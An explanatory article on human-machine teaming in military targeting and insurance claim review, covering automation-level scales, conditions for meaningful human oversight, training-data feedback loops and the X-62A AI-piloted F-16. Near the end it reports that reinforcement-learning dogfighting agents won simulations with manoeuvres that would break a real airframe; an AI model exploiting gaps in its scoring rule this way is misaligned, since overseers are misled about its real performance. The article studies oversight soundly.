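# Human-machine teaming in the military and in companies: augmented intelligence and human oversight

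## What human-machine teaming and augmented intelligence mean

A human-machine team consists of people and AI systems that share a task and depend on each other's work. Most commonly, the machine finds, sorts or recommends something, and a person decides what to do about it. Armies now pick targets this way, and health insurers settle claims with nearly the same division of labour.

In the military version an intelligence analyst watches video from a drone or satellite. Computer-vision software, which recognises objects in images, draws a yellow box around each possible target, and the analyst checks the label. That is the routine on the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for targeting, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) sets it out. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.)

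An early version of this technology was running in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the software detected a vehicle the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The software was correct that there was a vehicle, but people had to judge who was in it and whether there was reason to fire on it.

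An office example comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. A Cigna algorithm compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that the company accepts for that diagnosis. It flags mismatches, and company doctors then sign the refusals in batches, according to former employees cited by Consumer Action (2023). *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, an article in the trade publication Becker's, reports more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Cigna told ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum, that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings.

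In both cases, a person confirms what the software proposes and looks mainly at those proposals. If the detector misses a vehicle, no yellow box marks it, so the person may miss it too.

### Who decides, and about what

The vehicle detector and the claims checker are both narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. They are also decision-support systems, which offer assessments that a person may accept or reject. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, classifies that software as a decision-support system. Augmented intelligence is an arrangement in which such a system informs or recommends and a person decides. In autonomous operation, the machine selects and carries out actions without approval of each one, once someone has started it. The difference lies more in the arrangement than in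 the software, because the same detector could mark objects on an analyst's screen or steer a munition into them.

Engineers describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop does neither while the system runs. Human Rights Watch applied the three terms to weapons in a 2012 report, though legal definitions of an autonomous weapon vary. People who build models also use "human in the loop" to mean that a person labels examples or corrects outputs so that the model learns from them.

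A single system can put the person in several of these positions at once, because autonomy belongs to a function, not to a whole machine. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2021), by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, therefore poses two questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A spacecraft that switches itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that function, even if ground controllers command everything else.

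Health insurance is a less obvious case. In July 2026 UnitedHealth's chief financial officer told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Stacie Sutter, whose firm bills insurers on behalf of hospitals and doctors, agrees in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* that such statements are technically true. But the software approves straightforward requests without a doctor and sends the rest to a clinician. It therefore determines which requests a person reviews, and a person is in the loop for refusals but not for the automatic approvals.

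Official assurances about human oversight tend to cover only the last step of a decision. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has run a pilot called WISeR in six states since January 2026, and its administrators promise that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has sued for records of how the pilot performs and alleges that it refuses payment too often. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, gives a similar assurance that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio* (March 2026), a Croatian news item that relays Reuters. Both statements may be accurate, but neither explains how a case reached the person or what the person could see. To describe that, researchers use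 finer scales of automation, which split a decision into its stages.

### Where the idea came from

The wish to strengthen human judgement with machines is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1956 the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued that solving a problem largely means selecting the right item from a set. He reasoned that machines can amplify intelligence because they can amplify selection.

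*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a division of labour in which people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. The obstacle was the computer's delay. In Licklider's example, a commander trying to direct a battle with a computer of the time formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week gets 47 seconds of calculation and a sheet of numbers 20 feet long. At Cigna, by contrast, the software had its answer ready and the doctor was the slower part, taking 1.2 seconds. Of the four jobs Licklider gave to people, the doctor kept only evaluation, and did little of it.

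In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Karpathy (2023) reads Licklider as allowing that augmentation might be a temporary stage on the way to full automation, though one long enough to be worth thinking through.

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force's office of scientific research, was more concerned with comprehension. Engelbart wanted technology to directly help people understand complex situations, isolate the factors that matter and solve problems. Software that lets a doctor sign fifty refusals in ten seconds, as one former Cigna physician described, does not meet this demanding standard, because it increases the doctor's output without improving their understanding of the patients.

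The Pentagon took up human-machine teaming in the Third Offset Strategy of the mid-2010s, a search for technology that would offset the growing strength of rival powers. The first two offsets had been nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons. Bob Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up the strategy team, and Drew Cukor, a marine intelligence officer, joined it in 2016. Cukor had written about how human and computer-based intelligence systems complement each other, and he persuaded Work to concentrate on AI, as Probasco recounts. In 2017 Work put him in charge of a new unit for "algorithmic warfare", Project Maven, which was the source of the software used at Barisha.

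Early on, the team sent algorithms to Somalia to identify objects in drone footage, but the special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. Later, during a live US raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Yet more than half of the software's detections were still wrong, according to Lawfare. Much of the case for keeping a person involved is that a detector that is wrong half the time can help an analyst who checks every detection, but is dangerous if the analyst doesn't.

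### The dispute over the word "team"

Not everyone accepts the word "team" for people working with machines. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that describing a machine as a perfect teammate promises more than designers can deliver and may deceive users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves the person's goals and the person stays in control.

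The National Academies committee saw merit in this but kept the word. Its test for a team is interdependence. A soldier relies on a gun or a map, but neither has its own role in the task, whereas an AI system with some freedom of action can have one. The committee pointed out that armed forces have long worked with animals, so the members of a military team need not all be human, and it denied that membership implies equal authority. It also conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being effective teammates, and it used the word partly to describe a goal for designers.

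Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) want a stricter definition of human-machine teaming in *What, Why and When?*, a Geneva Centre for Security Policy study for the Swiss defence department's technology foresight programme. They argue that the term is no use for analysis if it covers every use of a clever machine. The British defence ministry describes human-machine teaming as the effective integration of humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems, and they show that this description fits even a lone operator flying a drone with image-recognition software. In their view, a true team needs two-way communication, tasks that pass back and forth as the situation changes, and shared mental models, meaning that each member has a model of the task and of what the others will do. On their scale from tool to team, Project Maven is near the tool end. The "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft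 that flies alongside a crewed one, is closer to a team but still falls short.

Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of the word "team". The committee wanted a goal for research, while Shneiderman worried that users may give a "teammate" the trust that a human colleague would have to earn. For oversight, his worry is more pressing. But the broad sense of "team", people and AI systems that share a task and depend on each other's work, has a practical advantage because it includes Cigna's doctors and Maven's analysts. The strict sense excludes them, although their mistakes have the same consequences under either definition.

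### More than one model, more than one person

Maven in 2017 could fairly be described as one operator using one narrow tool. That description fits fewer of the systems in use in 2026, which often combine narrow detectors with large language models, general-purpose systems that learn from web text, books and computer code. According to CSIS, vision models in the Maven Smart System produce detections, which language models then process. A former chief technology officer of the programme says the language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns across time, and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Insurers have similarly moved from rigid flagging software to generative models that draft submissions and handle appeals in several steps, according to TechTarget. Some of these products are AI agents, which use software tools to take a series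 of actions towards a goal and are usually built around a language model.

This changes what the person has to check. An analyst can look into a yellow box and see a truck or a tractor. A proposed course of action that draws on a thousand boxes offers nothing comparable to look at, and a false detection may vanish into the pattern. Errors also accumulate along the chain. Suppose that a detector is right nine times in ten, that a language model interprets a correct detection properly nine times in ten, and that the two fail independently. Then about one interpretation in five contains a mistake from somewhere. (The figures are invented for the sake of the arithmetic; real ones could be better or worse.)

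People using the Maven Smart System also work in a chain, with intelligence analysts passing their work to the officers who choose targets, who pass it on to the firing units. Each group may reasonably assume that someone earlier has looked closely.

### Four conditions of meaningful oversight

Having a person present does little to ensure oversight, so a definition has to specify what that person can do. Oversight is meaningful when a person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and does so when the machine is wrong. These four conditions can be used to test any claim that a human is in charge, whether an army or an insurer makes it. Boardman and Butcher gave a similar definition for a NATO working group in 2019, and the National Academies committee reproduces their list. They required freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time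 to engage with it, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

A reviewer needs information to judge a decision rather than just sign it. Cigna's system allowed doctors to refuse a claim without opening the patient's file, so nothing in the file could affect the result. Reviewers also need time, which is the easiest condition to measure, and 1.2 seconds is too little to review a medical file.

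Competence includes knowing the machine as well as the job. Probasco gives the example of soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps who noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed. They knew it could do better and worked with the developers to improve it. A newcomer with the same screen and the same time might have trusted the weaker detections.

People can lack authority even where the other conditions hold. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. Its internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping actual stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The newsletter is critical of the insurers, and the lawsuit it describes is pending. If the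 account is right, employees could see that a patient needed a longer stay and still have strong reason not to act on it.

The last clause of the definition, that the person does change the outcome when the machine is wrong, is the hardest to verify. A reviewer who agrees with the software 99 times in 100 may have excellent software or may have stopped looking. Telling which requires cases where someone else has established the right answer, and appeals provide a few. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that they won about 90% of the time. They presumably had the strongest cases, so their success rate is a poor guide to how many uncontested refusals were wrong.

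## How decisions are divided between people and machines

A quick way to tell augmented intelligence from autonomous operation is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. The machine is only recommending if the strike or refusal waits for a person's approval, but it is operating autonomously if the action goes ahead unless someone stops it, even with a person at the screen the whole time. One product can do both, as with the insurers' software that refers only some requests to a clinician.

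The test distinguishes the two arrangements, but it shows little about how much of the decision the machine has made before a person gets involved. Engineers have been developing scales to measure this since the 1970s.

### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale for dividing decisions between people and machines comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms during search and recovery. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth and nobody could yet build a fully independent robot, so engineers wanted to hand parts of a job to a computer and leave the rest to the operator. An experimental arm at Sheridan and Verplank's MIT laboratory could take a nut off a bolt this way. It gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met too much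 resistance, the nut was still on, so the arm turned it again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

The scale describes how much of such a job the computer has taken over. In the wording that has been common since 2000, the levels run roughly like this:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer lays out the full set of options.
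3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and its own rules settle whether the person hears of it.
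10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

At level 5, the machine acts only if a person approves, so the person is in the loop. Autonomous operation begins at level 6, where the machine acts unless the person objects, and the person is on the loop. Level 7 is awkward because the person finds out promptly, but only after the machine has acted. That may be soon enough to reverse the refusal of a claim, but not to undo a missile strike.

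The scale's main weakness is that it treats a decision as one event. Suppose two officers each use software that suggests one target, which puts both at level 4. One watches the drone video and can form a separate opinion of the vehicle. The other sees only a map symbol and a confidence score, and so depends far more on the machine. The scale doesn't capture this difference because it arises before the software suggests a target.

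### Four stages instead of one decision

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that people and machines share into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system is described by a profile of levels rather than a single score. They intended the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and they assumed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A designer first considers how a profile would affect the operator's workload, grasp of the situation, vigilance and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

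In a hospital, an alarm that draws attention to an abnormal symptom automates gathering, and software that combines symptoms into a diagnosis automates analysis. Recommending a treatment is part of choosing, and an infusion pump that delivers the drug automates acting. Each stage can be automated largely independently of the others. A doctor can take a fully automated diagnosis and choose the treatment unaided, or make the diagnosis without software and have it trigger an automatic treatment.

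The table below applies the model to a strike on a vehicle and a refused insurance claim. The cases are simplified from the Maven and Cigna systems, and the veto versions are invented for comparison. "High" means the machine does most of the work at that stage, and "low" means a person does. The numbers in the third row come from the ten-level scale.

| Stage | Strike: officer chooses | Strike: officer has only a veto | Claim: doctor chooses | Claim: doctor has only a veto |
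|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: software scans the video and marks vehicles | High: the same | High: software extracts the diagnosis and treatment codes | High: the same |
| Analysing it | High: software labels vehicles and ranks them as threats | High: the same | High: software finds that the codes do not match | High: the same |
| Choosing | Low (level 3): officer picks from a short list, or picks nothing | High (level 6): software picks a target and the officer has 60 seconds to object | Low (level 2): doctor opens the file and weighs paying, refusing or asking for records | High (level 6): software picks refusal and the doctor has until 5 p.m. to object |
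| Acting | Low: a crew fires on the officer's order | High: the weapon launches when the time runs out | Low: staff send the letter once the doctor signs | High: the letter goes out at 5 p.m. |

The versions differ only in the bottom two rows. The usual assurance that a human makes the final decision applies to the third row of the "chooses" columns, while the first two rows are as automated as in the autonomous version.

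Cigna's arrangement, as former employees described it, falls between the two claim columns. It was at level 5, and it counts as augmented intelligence under the do-nothing test because a refusal would not have gone out unless someone signed it.

### What the machine settles before anyone chooses

In a hypothetical example, software scans 1,000 vehicles in an area, marks 40 as possibly military and shows the three highest-ranked to an officer. The officer can strike any of the three or none, without pressure, but the software has already ruled out the other 997. If one of those is a rocket launcher, no person decided to leave it alone. If all three vehicles shown are farm trucks, their ranking as the top three threats out of 1,000 may bias the officer toward seeing them as military.

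The ten-level scale partly reflects this, since the computer discards options at level 3 but not at level 2. However, it doesn't show whether the person can get the discarded options back. An officer who can open the full list of 40 or go to the raw video can bypass the ranking, while one who can't must choose from the options the software kept.

The design of the screen can also remove options, though less obviously. If the only buttons are "strike" and "skip", the operator can't choose to watch the vehicle for another hour, although that may be the best choice. A claims screen that shows a mismatch between two codes, but not the doctor's note explaining the unusual treatment, gives the reviewer a reason to refuse the claim and no reason to pay it. In both cases a person acts last and could in principle do otherwise. But Ashby's point about selection applies, because whoever or whatever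 selects the shortlist has already done much of the work of solving the problem.

### Defaults, deadlines and batches

An organisation can move a system up the scale without changing its name, model or official description. The simplest way is to change the default, so that decisions take effect unless a reviewer objects, instead of waiting for the reviewer's approval. This moves the system from level 5 to level 6, even though the reviewer's screen, training and job title stay the same. For example, a reviewer might receive 200 proposed refusals a day and have time to read 150. If each refusal needs a signature, the remaining 50 wait, and the growing backlog eventually leads to complaints. If refusals take effect by default, the remaining 50 go out unread and no backlog builds up.

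Two systems at the same level can leave people with different amounts of control, depending on the deadline. The 1978 version of level 6 had the computer inform the person in plenty of time to stop the action, but the later version allows a restricted time, which could be ten minutes or ten seconds. If an officer needs 40 seconds to check an image properly, a 60-second window is enough for one target. If three targets arrive together, the officer can check one, and the system proceeds with the other two without a proper human check. So a system can become more autonomous simply because its workload increases. Deadlines matter at level 5 too, where a person who must clear a certain number of cases an hour has limited time for each, even if the screen shows no clock.

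Batch approval still requires a person to sign off, but the sign-off means less. A reviewer can accept fifty proposals with one click, but to reject one they must first find it, which may mean opening all fifty. In practice, each proposal goes ahead unless the reviewer picks it out, so the reviewer has a veto, even though the record will show an approval.

Some arithmetic makes the problem plainer. If 2% of proposals are wrong, and the errors are independent of each other, a batch of $n$ proposals contains at least one error with probability

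$$1 - 0.98^{n}.$$

If 2% of a machine's proposals are wrong, a reviewer who always agrees has a 2% chance of approving a mistake when reviewing a single proposal, but about a 64% chance of approving at least one mistake in a batch of fifty.

These changes also combine. If a reviewer receives a list of 300 refusals at four o'clock, and they take effect at five unless the reviewer objects, the reviewer has 12 seconds for each. Rules written in general terms may not prevent this. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that phrase doesn't specify the stage at which a person must exercise judgment or how long they must have. Checking a claim of human approval requires knowing what happens to cases nobody looks at, how long a reviewer has for each case, and how many cases the reviewer can approve with one signature.

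### The case against levels

Some engineers think that dividing autonomy into levels does more harm than good. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Pentagon's scientific advisers, urged the department to stop arguing about levels, partly because control moves between people and machines during a single mission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, the Board thought the armed forces were making too little use of autonomy, by which it meant the automation of a particular function within programmed limits. In place of levels, the Board proposed a framework with three facets. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing, lists one of them as the "cognitive echelon", or scope of control. The operator of one drone and the commander of several can delegate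 different tasks at the same time.

No single level of automation describes a surveillance drone throughout an ordinary flight, and an average of the levels across its four phases would be even less accurate. On the way out, the autopilot flies and the operator watches. Over the search area, the software marks vehicles while the operator steers the camera. Before a strike, the operator approves the target. If the radio link fails on the way home, the drone returns to base with nobody in control.

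The Board's report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to go further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). The myths they list include the ideas that levels of autonomy are clearly separated and that autonomy has only one dimension. They distinguish self-sufficiency, roughly how well a machine can look after itself, from self-directedness, how free it is to set its own course. A drone that can stay up for a day without help but goes only where someone sends it has high self-sufficiency and little self-directedness. The list, as the University of Colorado Boulder reproduces it, also includes the belief that full autonomy removes the need for people to collaborate with the machine.

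Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously readers took the levels. The National Academies committee complains that people misread them to mean that any control the machine gains is control the person loses. Coarse labels are still common. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, gives each kind of system one rating for autonomy and one for human involvement, and it rates human-AI teaming systems high on both. That is possible if the person and the machine control different functions, but the ratings don't show who controls which, and oversight requires knowing that.

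Defenders of the approach can accept most of this. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others answers some of the doubts about using it in design. NASA training slides reduce the model to two stages: working out what is going on and deciding what to do about it.

The criticism seems right about rating a whole machine, but much weaker against rating one function at one moment. After a bad strike, an investigator can use the stages as a list of places to look, asking who or what gathered the information, analysed it, chose the target and fired in the minute before the weapon's release. The profile for that minute may differ completely from the profile ten minutes earlier, but then the investigator just needs two tables.

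### Which stages are riskiest to automate

If the stages differ in risk, experiments in which the automation fails should show the difference. Researchers expect more automation to improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Three of the four had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

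The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, counting a later stage or a higher level as more automation. It compared that ranking with the ranking of the results using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. People generally did better at routine performance with more automation (average tau +0.51). When the automation broke down and people had to take the task back, they generally did worse if it had been more automated (−0.34). Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29).

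In six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice, the benefit in routine work rose to +0.68, and the figure for taking the task back fell to −0.90. On this evidence, the dangerous step is moving from software that informs a person to software that selects the action. A plausible reason is that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better when the machine stops.

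The −0.90 is fairly weak evidence, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured what happened after a breakdown, and most of the 18 used students as operators. It is also a poor match for the problem of oversight, since taking over from a machine that has visibly stopped is a different task from noticing that a running machine has given bad advice. The meta-analysis counted failures to notice as signs of poor situation awareness, where the trend was weaker, and it has no separate figure for targets the software never marked. It therefore gives a reason to keep people making the choices, but no reason to think that automating the earlier stages is safe.

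An experiment closer to the strike in the table supports the same conclusion. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation of a pilot's task. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. The paper concludes that pilots should keep the final release on performance grounds alone, apart from ethics. However, a pilot who responds quickly may still accept a target that the computer has misidentified.

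The main challenge to the lumberjack model comes from a more realistic setting. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning put expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, where a computerised system helped them work through procedures at several degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the fault no worse than crews with less, and their situation awareness was better on one measure. The researchers concluded that their results "fail to provide any support for the lumberjack model".

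Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a valve failure, not a failure of the support system. The system kept working throughout, so it is hardly surprising that more help with the fault did no harm. They also objected that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the awareness measure captured whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were at the time. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

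The point about the valve is strong, and it limits what the simulator study can show about faulty advice. But the critics also make a good point about the earlier experiments. In an exchange over the usefulness of levels, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not predict what happens in a control room. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included few studies of real operators, and call the question open for real workplaces. A better test would give experienced staff a support system that sometimes recommends the wrong action, vary whether they choose the action or can only veto the system's choice, and count the errors they catch.

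## How operators train the models they work with

The people who review a machine's output often help train it too. Their labels define what the model should detect, and their corrections become new training examples. If a reviewer misses an error, the next version of the model may learn it as a correct answer and repeat it in other cases.

### From labelled examples to a working model

Suppose a team wants software that finds trucks in drone video. People first draw a box around each truck in several thousand frames and label it, which is also called annotation. The model learns what a truck is only from these labelled boxes. The labelling instructions therefore have to specify whether to count a burnt-out truck, or a truck under a net with one wheel showing. Otherwise, each labeller will decide differently.

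To find out how consistent the labels are, the team gives two people the same images and compares their answers. Raw agreement makes them look better than they are, since two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement, removes that part:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two labellers each call half the images military and half civilian. If they were guessing, both would say "military" for a quarter of the images and "civilian" for another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by guessing.

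Adjusting for chance agreement makes a big difference for rare objects. If each labeller marks 5% of frames as containing a rocket launcher, chance agreement is 90.5%, nearly all of it on frames that neither marks. Observed agreement of 95% then gives a kappa of only 0.47. Even a kappa of 1 doesn't show that the labels are right, because two labellers who have never seen a certain kind of tractor may both call it a truck every time.

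Engineers then divide the labelled frames, perhaps using 8,000 of 10,000 to fit the model and keeping 2,000 to test it. During fitting, the model predicts what is in a frame, and a program measures how far the prediction is from the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next prediction is slightly closer. This repeats many times. Testing on the held-back frames shows whether the model has learned something general or only memorised its examples.

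Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the test frames into the training set, and the model can score well by memorising them. Holding back whole flights for testing is a fairer test. But it still only compares the model's output with the labels. If the labellers always mistook a tractor for a truck, the same mistake by the model is scored as correct.

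Once the model is in use, operators delete false boxes, draw missing ones and change wrong labels. The software stores these corrections, and engineers add them to the training data, train a new version and test it before release. This can adapt the model to conditions that the first labels did not cover, such as snow or a new kind of camouflage.

Operators can't make some useful corrections by changing a single label. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that the weather affected their algorithm, but they had to compare many detections with what they remembered of its earlier performance.

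### How missed errors return as training data

Stored corrections include only the mistakes that operators catch. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them are wrong, and operators catch 40. The log then shows 40 corrections, which suggests an error rate of 4% when the true rate is 10%. The other 60 errors are logged as outputs that a person reviewed and accepted. If engineers retrain the model on the whole log, the training data will include those 60 errors labeled as correct.

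The log counts only the errors that operators catch, so the error rate it shows falls when they miss more. If they had caught 90 of the 100 errors, the log would show a 9% error rate and 10 wrong labels would return to the training data. If they were tired and caught only 10, it would show 1% and 90 wrong labels would return. A manager who sees the rate fall from 9% to 1% can't tell from the log whether the model has improved or the operators are checking less carefully.

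The 60 missed errors are also unlikely to be random. Operators catch the obvious mistakes, so the ones left tend to look right to a person. Retraining then corrects the model's crude errors and reinforces its plausible ones. Testing won't reveal this if the test examples come from the same log. A new version that fixed the 40 caught errors and repeated the 60 missed ones would match the log perfectly, even though 6% of its answers were wrong.

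Operators can also introduce errors. If 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and operators fix 40 of those but also "correct" 20 outputs that were right, the log contains 60 corrections, or 6%, and 80 wrong labels go back into the model. Objects that the model never flagged are even harder to recover. If the model misses a truck and no operator spots it, the frame is logged as an empty road.

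The best remedy I know of in principle is old-fashioned sampling.

One person draws 200 of the 1,000 outputs at random, and a second person labels them without seeing the model's answers. About 20 of the model's answers should be wrong, which puts the error rate near 10%, give or take four percentage points. Engineers can also retrain only on outputs that an operator opened and checked, provided the software records which ones those were, since batch approval would make checked and unchecked outputs look the same.

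### Labelling for Project Maven

Project Maven depends on labelling at a very large scale. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, runs a Maven programme whose vision algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling". It set up a labelling contract called Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years. The agency invited bids at the end of September 2024 (Edwards, 2024). A year later it chose Enabled Intelligence, a start-up then five years old, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Agency officials told Breaking Defense that Sequoia is the US government's largest AI labelling project to date.

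The $708 million is a ceiling on what the agency may spend on labelling, an average of at most about $100 million a year, and does not measure the quality of the labels. A contractor's staff label the images, while military analysts use the resulting detectors. The labellers may apply their written rules consistently and reach a high kappa among themselves, yet disagree with an analyst who knows what a farm truck looks like in a particular district. The agency could measure this gap by having analysts label a sample of the contractor's images.

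Video is accumulating faster than anyone could label it by hand. Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026). That is 57 years of continuous video, or 1.8 billion frames at one frame a second, so somebody has to choose which frames people will see. A common shortcut is to have an existing model draw boxes around objects and people correct them, but labellers may then accept plausible mistakes, just as operators do.

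### Ukraine's combat video

Ukraine has collected millions of hours of drone footage since Russia's invasion in February 2022. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the new defence minister, announced that Ukraine would let allies train their software on its combat data. The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage* reports that he described the data as one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations.

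Companies reach the data through two platforms. In January 2026, Gosselin-Malo reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that one of them, Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukraine built with Palantir, lets Ukrainian defence firms train and check their algorithms in a secure environment. More than 100 firms have since gained access, according to the defence ministry's figures in *Development of interceptor drones*. They work with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, mainly to build interceptors that can find and hit Shahed attack drones.

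The other platform, Avengers AI Labs, holds more than 5 million annotated frames showing tanks, artillery, infantry and aircraft. Most of the frames come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Britain became the first foreign country to gain access, on 25 September 2026. Up to a dozen British companies may use the frames inside a secure perimeter but can't download them. About 30 Ukrainian firms already use the platform. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays the New York Times, adds that access is free on condition that the Ukrainian army receives a licence for any resulting software.

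The main strength of this material is its variety. It includes tanks in winter, trucks in the dark and thermal images, on which a detector trained on clear daylight video would probably do badly. But the number of frames overstates that variety. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* quotes Fedorov as saying that the millions of annotated images came from "tens of thousands of combat flights". If 5 million frames came from 50,000 flights, each flight would supply 100 on average, and many of those would show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle. The number of flights is a better guide to how much the model can learn, and developers need to know which frames came from which flight for a fair test.

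To protect soldiers who are still fighting, Ukraine strips identifying details from the data and releases it after a delay, so a model trained on it learns what the front looked like some time ago. If Russian units change their camouflage in the meantime, operators will see the change before it appears in the released data, and their corrections will matter more than that data.

One company head claims that his model's rate of false signals during training was below 5%, according to Fakti.bg. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. Suppose the software examines 1,000 frames, of which 10 contain a vehicle. If 5% of its alarms are false, 19 alarms in 20 are correct. If it raises a false alarm on 5% of the 990 empty frames, it produces about 50 false alarms and at most 10 true ones, so roughly five alarms in six are wrong. Neither interpretation accounts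 for vehicles the software missed, and a result from training may not hold in combat.

### Test pilots and the X-62A

Engineers use reinforcement learning to train the AI agents that fly the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The agents try out actions and a scoring rule rewards good results, so they don't need labelled examples. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the dogfighting agents learned from billions of simulations instead of pilots' reports. People apply their judgement when they write the scoring rule, choose the scenarios and limit what the aircraft may do.

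The agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with a manoeuvre that would have broken a real aircraft. The team added structural limits before the live flights.

In December 2022 AI agents flew the aircraft 12 times. Engineers could update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours, according to the 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. In 2023 the agents flew dogfights against crewed F-16s. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. The programme's manager declined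 to say who won.

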